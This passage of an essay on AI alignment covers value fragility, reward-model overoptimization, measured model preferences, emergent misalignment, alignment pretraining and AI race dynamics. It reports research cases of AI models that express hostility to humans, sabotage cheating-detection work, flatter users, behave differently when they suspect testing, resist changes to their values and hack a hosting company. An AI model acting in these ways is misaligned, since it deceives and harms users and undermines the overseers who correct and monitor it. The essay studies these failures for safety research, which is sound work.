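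Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who are free to live almost as they like, with no war, a restored natural world and very little animal suffering. Even this society could contain an enormous moral mistake that nobody living there noticed. Digital minds might vastly outnumber people. If people owned them like software, their lives might be far worse than they could have been. If digital minds could vote, they might soon control society, which would be a disaster on any view that gives special importance to human values. People might also fill the world with blissful machines when achievement and friendship matter too, or spend resources on achievement and friendship when only bliss matters. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't say which moral views are right, but they think there is often no safe choice that most reasonable views would accept.

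They therefore suggest that the value of the future may be a product of many factors. In their toy model, each factor is an independent random number between 0 and 1. With five factors, four scores of 1 and one of 0.1 average 0.82 but multiply to 0.1. Across all futures, the expected value is about 0.03, and three quarters score below 0.034. The best feasible future, which they put at the 99.9th percentile here, scores about 0.48. Only about 1.5 percent of futures score at least half of that.

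The result depends heavily on the factors being independent. A society that reasons carefully about digital minds would probably reason carefully about population size and space settlement too. If a single cause moved all five together, about 13 percent of futures would be mostly great, almost nine times as many as when the factors are independent. The model also assumes that values multiply, which is the main point in dispute.

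Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore look at which moral views make a mostly-great future easy to reach. They call such views "easygoing" and the others "fussy". A view is fussy if it holds that value grows in proportion to the resources people use well. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on such a view a perfect civilization that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. To reach a mostly-great future, a civilization would also have to use its resources in almost exactly the best way, because the best uses are probably far better than the typical ones.

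An easygoing view needs an upper limit on value that is low enough for people to get near. The limit has to apply to the difference humanity makes. If it applied to the whole universe, our contribution would be so small that value would again grow roughly in proportion to resources. The limit also has to apply to the total left after subtracting bad things from good things.

The last condition makes a surprising difference. Suppose $x$ star systems full of good lives are worth $x/(x+1)$, so that one is worth 0.5 and the total never reaches 1. A civilization has a billion good systems and three that are as bad as the others are good. If we subtract the bad systems from the good ones before applying the formula, 999,999,997 good systems remain and the value is almost exactly 1. If we apply the formula to the good and the bad separately, the good systems are worth almost 1 and the bad ones $-0.75$,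 leaving about 0.25. On this second view, the future is mostly great only if people eliminate nearly everything bad.

Moorhouse and MacAskill find the easygoing view implausible. It implies that a million galaxies of good lives and a million equally bad galaxies would together be worth no more than extinction, but that adding a single star system with a common-sense utopia would make the whole mostly great. It may also imply that extinction is preferable, if there is no limit on how bad a future can be. But views on which value grows in proportion to resources also have a strange implication, that a 0.001 percent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia in our solar system. Many people would find that at least as hard to accept.

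"Fragile" also means something milder here than it did in 2009. Yudkowsky feared a future with almost nothing of value in it, while Moorhouse and MacAskill worry mostly about futures that might be wonderful by today's standards but fall far short of the best. A machine that got human values wrong in the second way could still leave everyone alive and happy.

### Surviving and flourishing

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) works out what this would mean for priorities. "Surviving" is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe that destroys nearly all future value, such as extinction or a takeover by misaligned AI. "Flourishing" is how good the future will be if no such catastrophe happens, as a share of the best feasible future. He illustrates the comparison with 80 percent for surviving and 10 percent for flourishing, figures close to his own views.

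Eliminating the risk of catastrophe would raise the chance that people survive from 80 to 100 percent. If the future they survive into is worth 10 percent of the best feasible value, the gain is 2 percent of that value. Raising the future's worth from 10 to 100 percent, while the chance of survival stays at 80 percent, would gain 72 percent, or 36 times as much. Raising it from 10 to 12.5 percent would do as much good as eliminating the whole risk of catastrophe. The first three rows of the table use MacAskill's figures, and the last shows the result if a good future is easy to reach.

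| Chance of surviving | Value if people survive | Gain from ensuring survival | Gain from perfecting the future | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2% | 72% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25% | 90.25% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01% | 98.01% | 9,801 |
| 80% | 90% | 18% | 8% | 0.44 |

The comparison depends almost entirely on how good the future is likely to be by default, which is again the question of fragility. It also measures only the size of the two problems. MacAskill thinks flourishing may be much harder to improve, and concludes only that the two deserve roughly similar priority.

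### What would settle each question

According to Arbital, human values would prove not to be complex if someone found a reliable way to specify an AI's goals in a short program, and running that AI achieved enough of the possible value. Before such an AI was run, the most convincing evidence would be a short rule that people from very different moral traditions accepted after long reflection, even after seeing the strangest worlds it would produce. Nobody can prove that no such rule exists, but researchers could test how well rules of different lengths predict people's considered judgements about new cases. Values would look fairly simple if accuracy stopped improving after a page or so, and complex if every extra page helped. Neuroscientists could also narrow down how complex the inborn part of human values is by finding out how many separate social drives the genome specifies.

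Researchers could test for fragility by giving AI agents copies of a goal that contain known defects, letting the agents pursue these goals with increasing power in a simulated world, and asking people to judge the results. The case for fragility would be stronger if small omissions regularly ruined the outcome, and much weaker if the losses stayed roughly in proportion to the defects, even for the most powerful agents.

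No experiment can decide whether the goods in a life or a civilization multiply, because that is partly a moral question. Moorhouse and MacAskill's gambles at least let us ask people about it. Suppose someone, after careful reflection, prefers a guaranteed common-sense utopia to a 60 percent chance of the best feasible future and a 40 percent chance of extinction. That person thinks the utopia is worth more than 60 percent as much as the best future, and should be satisfied with any copy of human values accurate enough to produce it.

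## Do systems trained on human data acquire concern for others?

In most of the thought experiments behind this worry, a programmer writes a goal into a machine that has had little contact with people. Developers instead build their strongest systems from a language model, a program that learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, most of it written by people about things that matter to them. A program that can predict how a letter of condolence continues has learned something about grief. So a developer who can't define kindness might still build a machine that has learned a great deal about it. The early argument didn't account for this possibility in this form.

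### The dispute over knowing and caring

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, thought GPT-4 should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, gave reasonable answers to most ethical questions and generally did what users meant instead of what they literally said. Barnett agreed that MIRI had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values. But he thought MIRI had also expected people to have great trouble specifying those values, which he took to mean having a function they could consult to find out how good an outcome is. A machine's understanding doesn't give people such a function, because the machine might lie or stay silent. GPT-4 came close to providing one, since anyone could describe an outcome to it and get a verdict nearly as reliable as an average person's.

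MIRI's talk at Google had used the story of Mickey Mouse's broom, which floods the workshop, and the speaker had called it fairly realistic for fiction about AI. Barnett didn't expect near-future AI systems to behave like the broom. He argued that if developers learned how to make an AI care about some function, they would now have a decent function to give it, but he didn't claim that GPT-4 itself cared about anyone.

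MIRI answers that the hard part was always getting a system to care about what people want, rather than to know it. Rob Bensinger of MIRI had argued this years earlier in the essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care". A superintelligence would understand exactly what its makers meant, but it would have grown out of a simpler program whose goal they had to choose without a superintelligence to advise them. When it later worked out their real intentions, it would have no reason to adopt them. Barnett quotes MIRI's comparison with humans, who don't give up contraception when they learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction.

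Yudkowsky, replying to Barnett, distinguished what a machine predicts from what it prefers. He said he had never doubted that a superintelligence could predict what people would approve of. In his view, the complexity of human values mattered because all of it had to get into the machine's preferences. He thought better prediction would help with that about as much as smoother ball bearings would help build a perpetual motion machine. Barnett had cited Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, in which someone wishes for their mother to be out of a burning building and the wish is granted by throwing her out of it. Yudkowsky has since added a note to the essay in which he denies that it was ever about what an AI could understand.

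Barnett's readers argued about whether having a usable function helps. One suggested that the goal could now be very short, since a programmer could write "call GPT and ask it what's good". Another replied that "dial a random phone number and ask" is just as short and solves nothing. Others thought this comparison unfair because a language model could be part of the superintelligence and share its knowledge, while a stranger on the phone would be slower and know less than the superintelligence.

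Barnett seems right that specifying values has become easier, and this weakens the second claim in the worry as Yudkowsky and his colleagues first stated it. His critics are right that this leaves open whether an AI would be motivated by those values, as he said himself. But their distinction between predicting and preferring is less clear in a language model than in the machines they had imagined. A language model acts by producing text, and training on people's approval changes the text it produces. Children also learn some of their morals by predicting how others will react and letting the prediction guide them. Vojta Kovarik, one of the commenters who sided with MIRI, accepted that current models care about people's preferences. He thought the real problem was getting powerful AIs to care robustly, which means caring about nothing else, applying their concern correctly in new situations,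 and keeping it when they pursue their goals much harder.

A better understanding of people also makes the wrong goals easier to learn. Suppose training favours goals that are short to describe in terms of what the model already knows, and each extra bit of description halves a goal's chances. If "what is good for people" takes 20 bits and "what people will rate highly" takes 15, and both lead to the same behaviour in training, the ratings goal is $2^5 = 32$ times as likely. If the model learns more about people and both descriptions shrink by 10 bits, the ratio is still 32. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to measure the real ones, but the example shows why a model that understands people better may not be more likely to care about them.

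In an answer on their book's website headed *If AIs are trained on human data...*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that such training makes an AI more likely to care about the things people have words for, but say it doesn't help much. They compare this to a million monkeys at typewriters, which are far more likely to produce the first act of *Hamlet* than all of Shakespeare but will still fail. The comparison depends on the assumption that only a tiny range of values would be good enough, so it can't persuade anyone who thinks a rough copy of human values would keep most of what matters.

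The function may also be flawed. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked language models to judge what a person would pay for things. Someone who would pay \$30 for a lamp and \$20 for a clock should pay \$10 to exchange the clock for the lamp. The models' answers weren't consistent in this way, and no single utility function could reproduce them. Someone who wants advice can tolerate such errors, but a powerful machine that maximized the answers would look for the outcomes the model overrates most.

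### How a model gets its dispositions

Pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, only teaches a model to predict text. The pretrained model can continue a story about a nurse or a torturer. Further training is supposed to make it reliably behave like one character, a helpful and decent assistant.

One method uses people's choices. As Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, points out, it is hard to score something like a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, and it may be easier to choose between two such poems than to write a good one. So people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a second program, called a reward model, that gives each answer a number $r$. The reward model predicts that someone will prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$ with probability

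$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma(r(a) - r(b)), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

If two answers have equal rewards, the reward model predicts a 50 percent chance that a person will prefer the first. If the first answer's reward is higher by 2, the predicted chance is 88 percent. Developers adjust the reward model until its predictions match people's choices as closely as possible. They then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers get higher rewards, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the way it wrote before.

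Training a reward model on pairwise comparisons is a crude way to record what people value. Suppose ten people compare two jokes. Nine slightly prefer the first, while the tenth finds it deeply hurtful. The reward model learns to score the first joke about 2.2 points higher, since $\sigma(2.2)$ is 0.9, but that number doesn't show that anyone was hurt. Yudkowsky's rules for coherent extrapolated volition at least gave extra weight to strong objections. IEAI (2026), a brief from a German institute for AI ethics, describes such methods as assuming that preferences about a model's behaviour can stand in for values. For example, a developer might treat fairness as a preference for answers without offensive stereotypes.

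Another method is to train on written principles. In 2022 Anthropic introduced "constitutional AI", in which a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers according to a list of principles, and a model also does much of the comparing of answers that people did before. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 is far longer than the early lists. In it, Anthropic explains most of what it asks of Claude, sets only a few absolute prohibitions, and includes the interests of non-human beings among the things Claude should weigh. Anthropic also asks Claude, for now, to prioritize not undermining human oversight over its other ethical judgements, because training is imperfect and could give a model bad values without anyone, including the model, noticing.

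*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec in October around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The foundation is faithfulness, which means that a model should serve what people value, within limits OpenAI sets, and should ordinarily treat their instructions as the clearest sign of what they value. OpenAI removed much of its detailed guidance on style because it believes more capable models need judgement where instructions don't cover a situation. It is also exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter.

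Both documents use words like "harm" without defining them exactly, which Muehlhauser and Helm thought was nearly impossible. They can do this because the model learned from pretraining how people use these words. Yudkowsky's objection that any list leaves things out is also weaker when the model can fill in the gaps. But a document affects a model only after training turns it into rewards or examples. If a grader rewards answers that seem to follow the constitution, the model may learn to follow it, or only to produce answers that seem to.

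### When one number becomes the goal

A reward model is a proxy goal, so optimizing it too hard should eventually do harm, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Comparing thousands of answers by hand would have taken too long, so they used a large reward model in place of the human judge and trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then optimized a language model's answers against a small reward model and scored the results with the large one.

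The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. The pattern was regular enough for a formula. Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimized answers have moved from the original ones. When the method was to generate $n$ answers and keep the one with the highest score, the true score was close to

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

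where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. For reinforcement learning the formula was $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$. The table shows the shape of the first formula for made-up values, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$.

| Answers generated | Distance $d$ | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 148 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

With these values, choosing the best of 22,000 answers gives a result no better than choosing the best of 6. Reward models that were larger or were trained on more comparisons stayed reliable under more optimization.

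These were small models by present standards, but later work found the same problem in other forms. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found similar curves for methods that train directly on people's choices without a separate reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, scored answers with several reward models at once, which reduced the problem but didn't remove it because the reward models tended to make the same mistakes. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it flatter users excessively. OpenAI said one likely cause was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings, which had weakened the main reward that limited flattery.

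A much more capable system could search further for answers that score well, so the curves are a reason to worry about superintelligence. How much of a reason depends on whether the judge improves as fast as the system. Gao and colleagues also compared two language models, one about five times the size of the other, and the larger one peaked at about the same distance. So greater capability doesn't necessarily make over-optimization worse, though two sizes are weak evidence. A model trained on a reward also may not come to want the reward. Training strengthens whatever habits produced high-scoring answers, and these could include actually helping people.

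### Whether models have values at all

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for a utility function inside language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and had 23 models choose between pairs of them, with each pair in both orders. They then fitted a formula in which each outcome has an average utility $\mu$ and some random variation $\sigma$. The chance that a language model chooses outcome A over outcome B is

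$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{s}\right), \qquad s = \sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $s$ is the combined variation of the two outcomes. If A's average utility exceeds B's by $s$, the formula predicts that the model will choose A 84 percent of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better. The largest ones preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in fewer than 1 percent of the triples tested. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. Different large models also had similar utilities, which Mazeika and colleagues think may come from training on much the same text.

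Some of the values Mazeika and colleagues found were ugly. For each country, they fitted a curve, $a \ln N + b$, to the utility a model assigned to saving $N$ people from there, then compared the curves. GPT-4o appeared to value one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American ones, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If a model's concern for people comes from text, it may come with biases that nobody chose and that the model may deny when asked directly.

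The exact ratios are not very reliable. A reader who reran part of the experiment suspected that the models were answering which piece of news they would rather hear. The original wording offers a choice between, say, saving 600 people from one group and saving 500 from another, but doesn't say that the others will die. When the reader added that they would, GPT-4o's ratio of American to Japanese lives fell from about 6.2 to 1.7. The lead author replied that the wording was deliberate and that the new version describes different states of the world. He also said that letting the models reason before answering brought the ratios much closer to 1.

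The curve helps explain why the ratios move so much. If $a$ is the same for two countries, the ratio between their lives is $e^{\Delta b/a}$, where $\Delta b$ is the difference between their values of $b$. With $a = 1$, a difference of 2.3 gives a ratio of 10, and half that difference gives a ratio of only about 3. So a modest shift in the model's answers can look like a dramatic change in how it values lives. A logarithmic curve also implies that saving 10,000 people instead of 1,000 is worth no more than saving 10 instead of 1, which would be alarming in a superintelligence.

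Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used a harder test of consistency. They took 100 of the outcomes, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 other statements. A consistent model should choose an improved version of an outcome over a given alternative at least as often as it chose the version before. A model passed when no improvement made it choose the outcome less often. The table shows how often the three sizes of GPT-5.4 passed.

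| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped every model, but the largest model was less consistent than the mid-sized one. One small dip is enough to fail the test, but a model that always rejected an outcome, however good, would pass.

Consistent answers still might not affect what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first confirmed that seven models had consistent preferences about which lives to save and which policies to adopt. Utilities fitted to the models' choices predicted 94 percent of new choices. They then entered the models in a supposed competition to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt said that if the model's entry won, a sponsor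 would fund a particular outcome, which the model had earlier ranked either high or low.

Other language models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake. They preferred the entry written for the better outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is about chance. The models that wrote the entries could have done better, because when the prompt simply urged them to try hard, the judges preferred the result 76.8 percent of the time. But when the sponsor would fund something clearly harmful, their entries were worse, and beat those written with no mention of a sponsor in only 40.5 percent of comparisons.

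So GPT-4o's apparent preference for Japanese lives is poor evidence of a goal it would pursue. But the result for harmful causes suggests that some dispositions do influence a model's work. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, and that training may have had a deeper effect than whatever produced the rankings of countries.

None of these models closely resembles the single-minded maximizer of the early argument, and it is unclear whether more capable ones will. On the tests Mazeika and colleagues used, larger models were more consistent and less willing to accept future changes to their own values, as the story of Gandhi's pill would predict. Ajayi and colleagues found no trend in consistency with size. If consistency comes from longer reasoning, though, future systems will probably be more consistent, and it will matter a great deal which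 values they hold.

Developers can change a model's stated preferences. Mazeika and colleagues had a language model play a representative group of American citizens, recorded the group's choices, and trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to match them. The small model's agreement with the group's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent, and its political bias fell even though the training hadn't aimed to reduce it. But the citizens were simulated, and Zhou and Ackerman's experiment gives reason to doubt that the new preferences would affect what the model does outside the questionnaire.

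### How a small amount of training can produce ill will

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes without warning the user. The examples contained no discussion of ethics or people. The researchers then asked the model ordinary questions, such as what it would wish for. On a selected set of these questions, it gave hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no hostile answers to the same questions.

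The effect seems to come from what the examples suggested about the assistant's motives. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on this work, it didn't appear when the code was secure, or when the code had the same security flaws but the user had asked for them for teaching purposes. Among the models tested, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a Chinese coding model, showed the strongest effect.

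This is bad news about the stability of models' values, since a few thousand examples about something else undid extensive, careful training. But it also suggests that a model's good traits are connected. If honesty, care for users and goodwill towards humanity were separate, training on bad code would have damaged only one of them. Yudkowsky wrote at the time that this was possibly the best AI news of the year so far, for roughly that reason. If strengthening one good trait also improves the others, developers don't need to get every part of human values right separately, so the kind of omission he had feared is less likely.

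Flawed rewards can set off the same process. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating worked. When it learned to cheat, it also began to behave badly in ways it hadn't been trained to. When asked to work on a program for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time. The model mostly didn't develop this other bad behavior when the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable in that setting, so that cheating no longer implied anything about its character.

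A developer in a race could train a system on a slightly wrong reward and find that its whole attitude to people had changed. This is a more worrying route to disaster than a machine that cares only about passing tests. The change was easy to detect in the experiments because the models answered hostile questions frankly and sabotaged work clumsily. A superintelligence with the same attitude might answer less frankly and sabotage work more skilfully, which would make the change harder to detect.

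### Pretraining on examples of good behaviour

If a model's character depends on its training data, developers could improve that character by choosing better data. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They define an "alignment prior" as the range of good and bad behaviour that a model draws on when acting as a particular character, before it has had any training aimed at its conduct.

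The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most material about AI removed. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus about 1 percent of invented documents, such as news articles, research papers and science fiction, in which AIs faced difficult choices and behaved either badly or well. The researchers then gave each model 4,174 situations with two possible actions, one of which would help an AI keep power, deceive people or avoid shutdown. The table shows how often the models chose that action. Only some of the situations had matching invented documents.

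| What the model read | Situations with matching documents | Situations without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most AI content removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The improvement carried over to situations that the documents hadn't covered, so the good examples taught more than the specific answers they contained. It also lasted through further training in conversation and safety, which all four models received. After that training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs chose the bad action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the one trained on ordinary text. This is more encouraging than the experiment on compassion for animals, where ordinary training almost erased the advantage.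 Adding the documents only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit, and average performance on tests of ability fell by at most 4 percentage points.

Removing text about AI also helped, so warnings about dangerous AI, including stories about paperclip maximizers, may make models slightly more dangerous. But with two options, a model choosing at random would pick the bad one half the time, so a score of 45 percent might mainly show that the model had not learned what an AI should do. And after the further training, the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs did better than the one trained on ordinary text, perhaps because bad behaviour is easier to train away when a model already represents it clearly.

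This result is the most relevant to altruistic priors because it shows that developers can give a system some good dispositions before training it with rewards, and without defining goodness. But the models were small, and each only had to pick one of two written actions. They may have learned what a good AI would choose in a story. Nobody knows whether a system able to seize power would still act like that character when it could gain by acting differently.

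### Training in empathy

Some researchers have tried to build something closer to sympathy into models. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu and colleagues (2024) started from the finding that similar parts of the human brain respond to one's own pain and to other people's. They gave a model pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they were about the model or someone else, and trained it so that its internal activity was more alike for the two. They hoped the model would be less likely to deceive others if it processed them more like itself.

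In the test, a burglar asks the model which of two rooms to go to, and only one contains something valuable. The training reduced how often Mistral 7B, a small model, misled the burglar from 73.6 percent of the time to 17.2 percent. Two larger models misled the burglar every time before the training, and 9.3 and 2.7 percent of the time after it. The models kept most of their general ability.

The burglar scenario is a strange test of empathy, since most people would want to mislead a burglar. The result shows that the method makes models more honest in a situation similar to the training examples, but not that they care about the burglar, let alone the owner of the valuables. Developers also may not want more overlap between self and other in a superintelligence, which has to keep track of how people's needs differ from its own.

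Developers can also have AI systems look for better methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues used AI agents as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and flattery, and their best methods outperformed ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. The winner of a race might have many such agents and little time. If the agents can fix in days problems that would have taken people months, a developer may not need to know much about instilling concern for others when the race begins.

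The agents worked on failures that researchers already knew how to measure, so they had a score to improve. There is no such score for indifference to people in a system that behaves well whenever anyone is watching. If developers optimized a system hard enough to pass a test for this indifference, the test could fail as Gao and colleagues' small reward models did. An automated researcher could help with that only if it could also find what the existing tests miss and its own goals were good enough for people to trust its answer.

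### What result would settle the matter

A model that knows what people value behaves differently from one that also cares about them only when caring requires giving something up. A useful experiment would therefore put a model in situations where the answer people would rate highest isn't the best one for those affected, and where the model has strong evidence that nobody will check. A capable model might recognise the test, so researchers would also have to examine its internal workings for signs that it did. If increasingly capable models kept choosing what was best for people, even when this made them do somewhat worse at their assigned task, it would be hard to defend the view that they only predict human values.

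Researchers could also test how much training on a simple goal it takes to override any concern for others that a model learned from text. They could reward the same pretrained model for something like the number of orders a warehouse ships, increase the training in steps, and check at each step whether the model still avoided plans that injured bystanders whose safety did not affect the reward. They could then repeat the test on models of several sizes. If larger models needed more training before they began to ignore the bystanders, text would seem to give them a concern for others that deepens with ability. If they needed less, more capable systems would be easier to turn into the machine that Bostrom and Yudkowsky described.

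Evidence from inside the models would be stronger still. If researchers found the part of a network that represents how well other people are doing, they could disable it and see what changes. If the model cares about others, its decisions should change, including those where nobody has asked about ethics. A model that only represents welfare should become worse at describing it but make much the same decisions.

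Even a clear and reassuring trend would not settle the question, because every system in these experiments could be retrained or switched off afterwards. The argument about digits of pi concerns an agent that behaves well only while people can still retrain it or switch it off.

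## Does a race leave developers without the knowledge they need?

Competition may push developers to build a superintelligence before anyone knows how to make it care about others, when they could otherwise have waited. The rush may also crowd out the research that could have provided that knowledge.

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and that AI might improve faster than anyone could understand or control once it automated AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to make a slowdown possible, but did not ask for a slowdown itself. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. This is good evidence that developers feel rushed,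 at least at American companies, but rushed developers may still have the knowledge they need.

### How much safety rival teams give up

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects the precautions AI teams take. In the model, each of $n$ teams has a capability $c$, a random number between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest $c - s$ builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

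A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is its enmity. If $e$ is 0, it doesn't mind who wins, and if $e$ is 1, it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team could do better by changing only its own.

Take two teams with an enmity of 0.8 and $\mu = 1$. One has a capability of 0.9 and the other 0.7. If neither knows its own capability or its rival's, they reason in the same way and choose the same safety. Cutting safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises a team's chance of winning by about $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $se$. But the team already had a chance of $1/n$ of winning, and in that case the cut adds $\varepsilon$ to its risk of disaster. The two effects balance when

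$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en} = \frac{1}{0.8 \times 2} = 0.625$$

The more capable team wins, with a 37.5 percent chance of disaster.

If each team knows only its own capability, a team with capability $c$ chooses a safety level of $c/(en - e + 1)$. The stronger team, with capability 0.9, chooses $0.9/1.8 = 0.5$. It wins the race, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

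If both teams' capabilities are public, the safety the leader can maintain depends on how close its rival is. If the leader chose a safety of 0.5, the rival could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3. Winning that way would be worth nearly 0.3 to the rival, compared with $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$ for letting the leader win. The rival would therefore cut its safety, and the leader would have to do the same. The leader is secure only when its safety is no higher than the capability gap between the teams divided by their enmity, or $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$. At that level, the chance of disaster is 75 percent.

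The table uses the formulas from the paper to give the average risk across all the capabilities the teams might turn out to have.

| Teams | Enmity | $\mu$ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 37.5% | 63.0% | 58.7% |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1 | 75.0% | 80.2% | 79.2% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0% | 52.4% | 34.7% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 8 | 0% | 1.7% | 9.7% |
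| 5 | 0.8 | 8 | 0% | 0.7% | 21.9% |

Risk is lower when $\mu$ is large, because skill then matters more than shortcuts. It rises with enmity and usually with the number of teams. In the last two rows, however, adding teams lowers the risk if each knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then cut corners, and five teams are less likely than two to all be weak. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own.

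Even as enmity between two teams approaches zero, they still cause a disaster about a third of the time when $\mu = 1$ and each knows only its own capabilities. Each team would be almost as happy for the other to succeed as to succeed itself. But a weaker team takes fewer precautions, so each has a reason to keep its own precautions low enough to beat a rival that might be more reckless.

The model has only one round, assumes every team feels the same enmity toward its rivals, and leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. It also assumes the teams agree about how dangerous their shortcuts are, although a real team might think the danger imaginary and take more of them.

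A bigger limitation for the second claim is that, in the model, every team can be totally safe if it gives up enough speed. If the best known methods gave a safety of only 0.6, even a single developer with no rivals would cause a disaster 40 percent of the time. So the model explains why a developer might not use the safety methods it knows, but not why it would lack the knowledge it needs.

### How a race could slow down learning

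*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) gives some reasons why developers lack the knowledge they need. It warns the United States against racing China to superintelligence. The United States might lose. The race might also start a war, because a country that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage could strike first, and because much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, where tensions are already high. Finally, whichever country built the AI, everyone might lose control of it.

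They argue that a race would leave less time to work on alignment and draw people and money away from it. The two countries would find it harder to cooperate on safety research, and secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to debate the risks.

When any one of several developers can go ahead with a system, the least cautious one decides for everyone. This problem is called the "unilateralist's curse". If five developers are each 90 percent likely to recognize that a system isn't safe to build, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 41 percent ($1 - 0.9^5$).

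Developers' knowledge already seems to lag behind their systems. Rendall and colleagues cite evidence that leading models can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes behave differently as a result. Other models have knowingly broken rules to get a reward. This year an unreleased OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But this doesn't show that competition caused the ignorance. A developer with no competitors might have built the same systems a few years later and understood them no better.

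Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that US-associated actors are almost entirely responsible for the story that it is. They fear that American talk of a race will start one. The first claim in the worry is therefore much better supported for companies than for countries.

### What competition might teach

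Competition can also reward caution. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls this a "race to the top". *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes an essay in which Amodei says that when new employees joined because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then usually become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this but points out that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which pushes its rivals to go faster.

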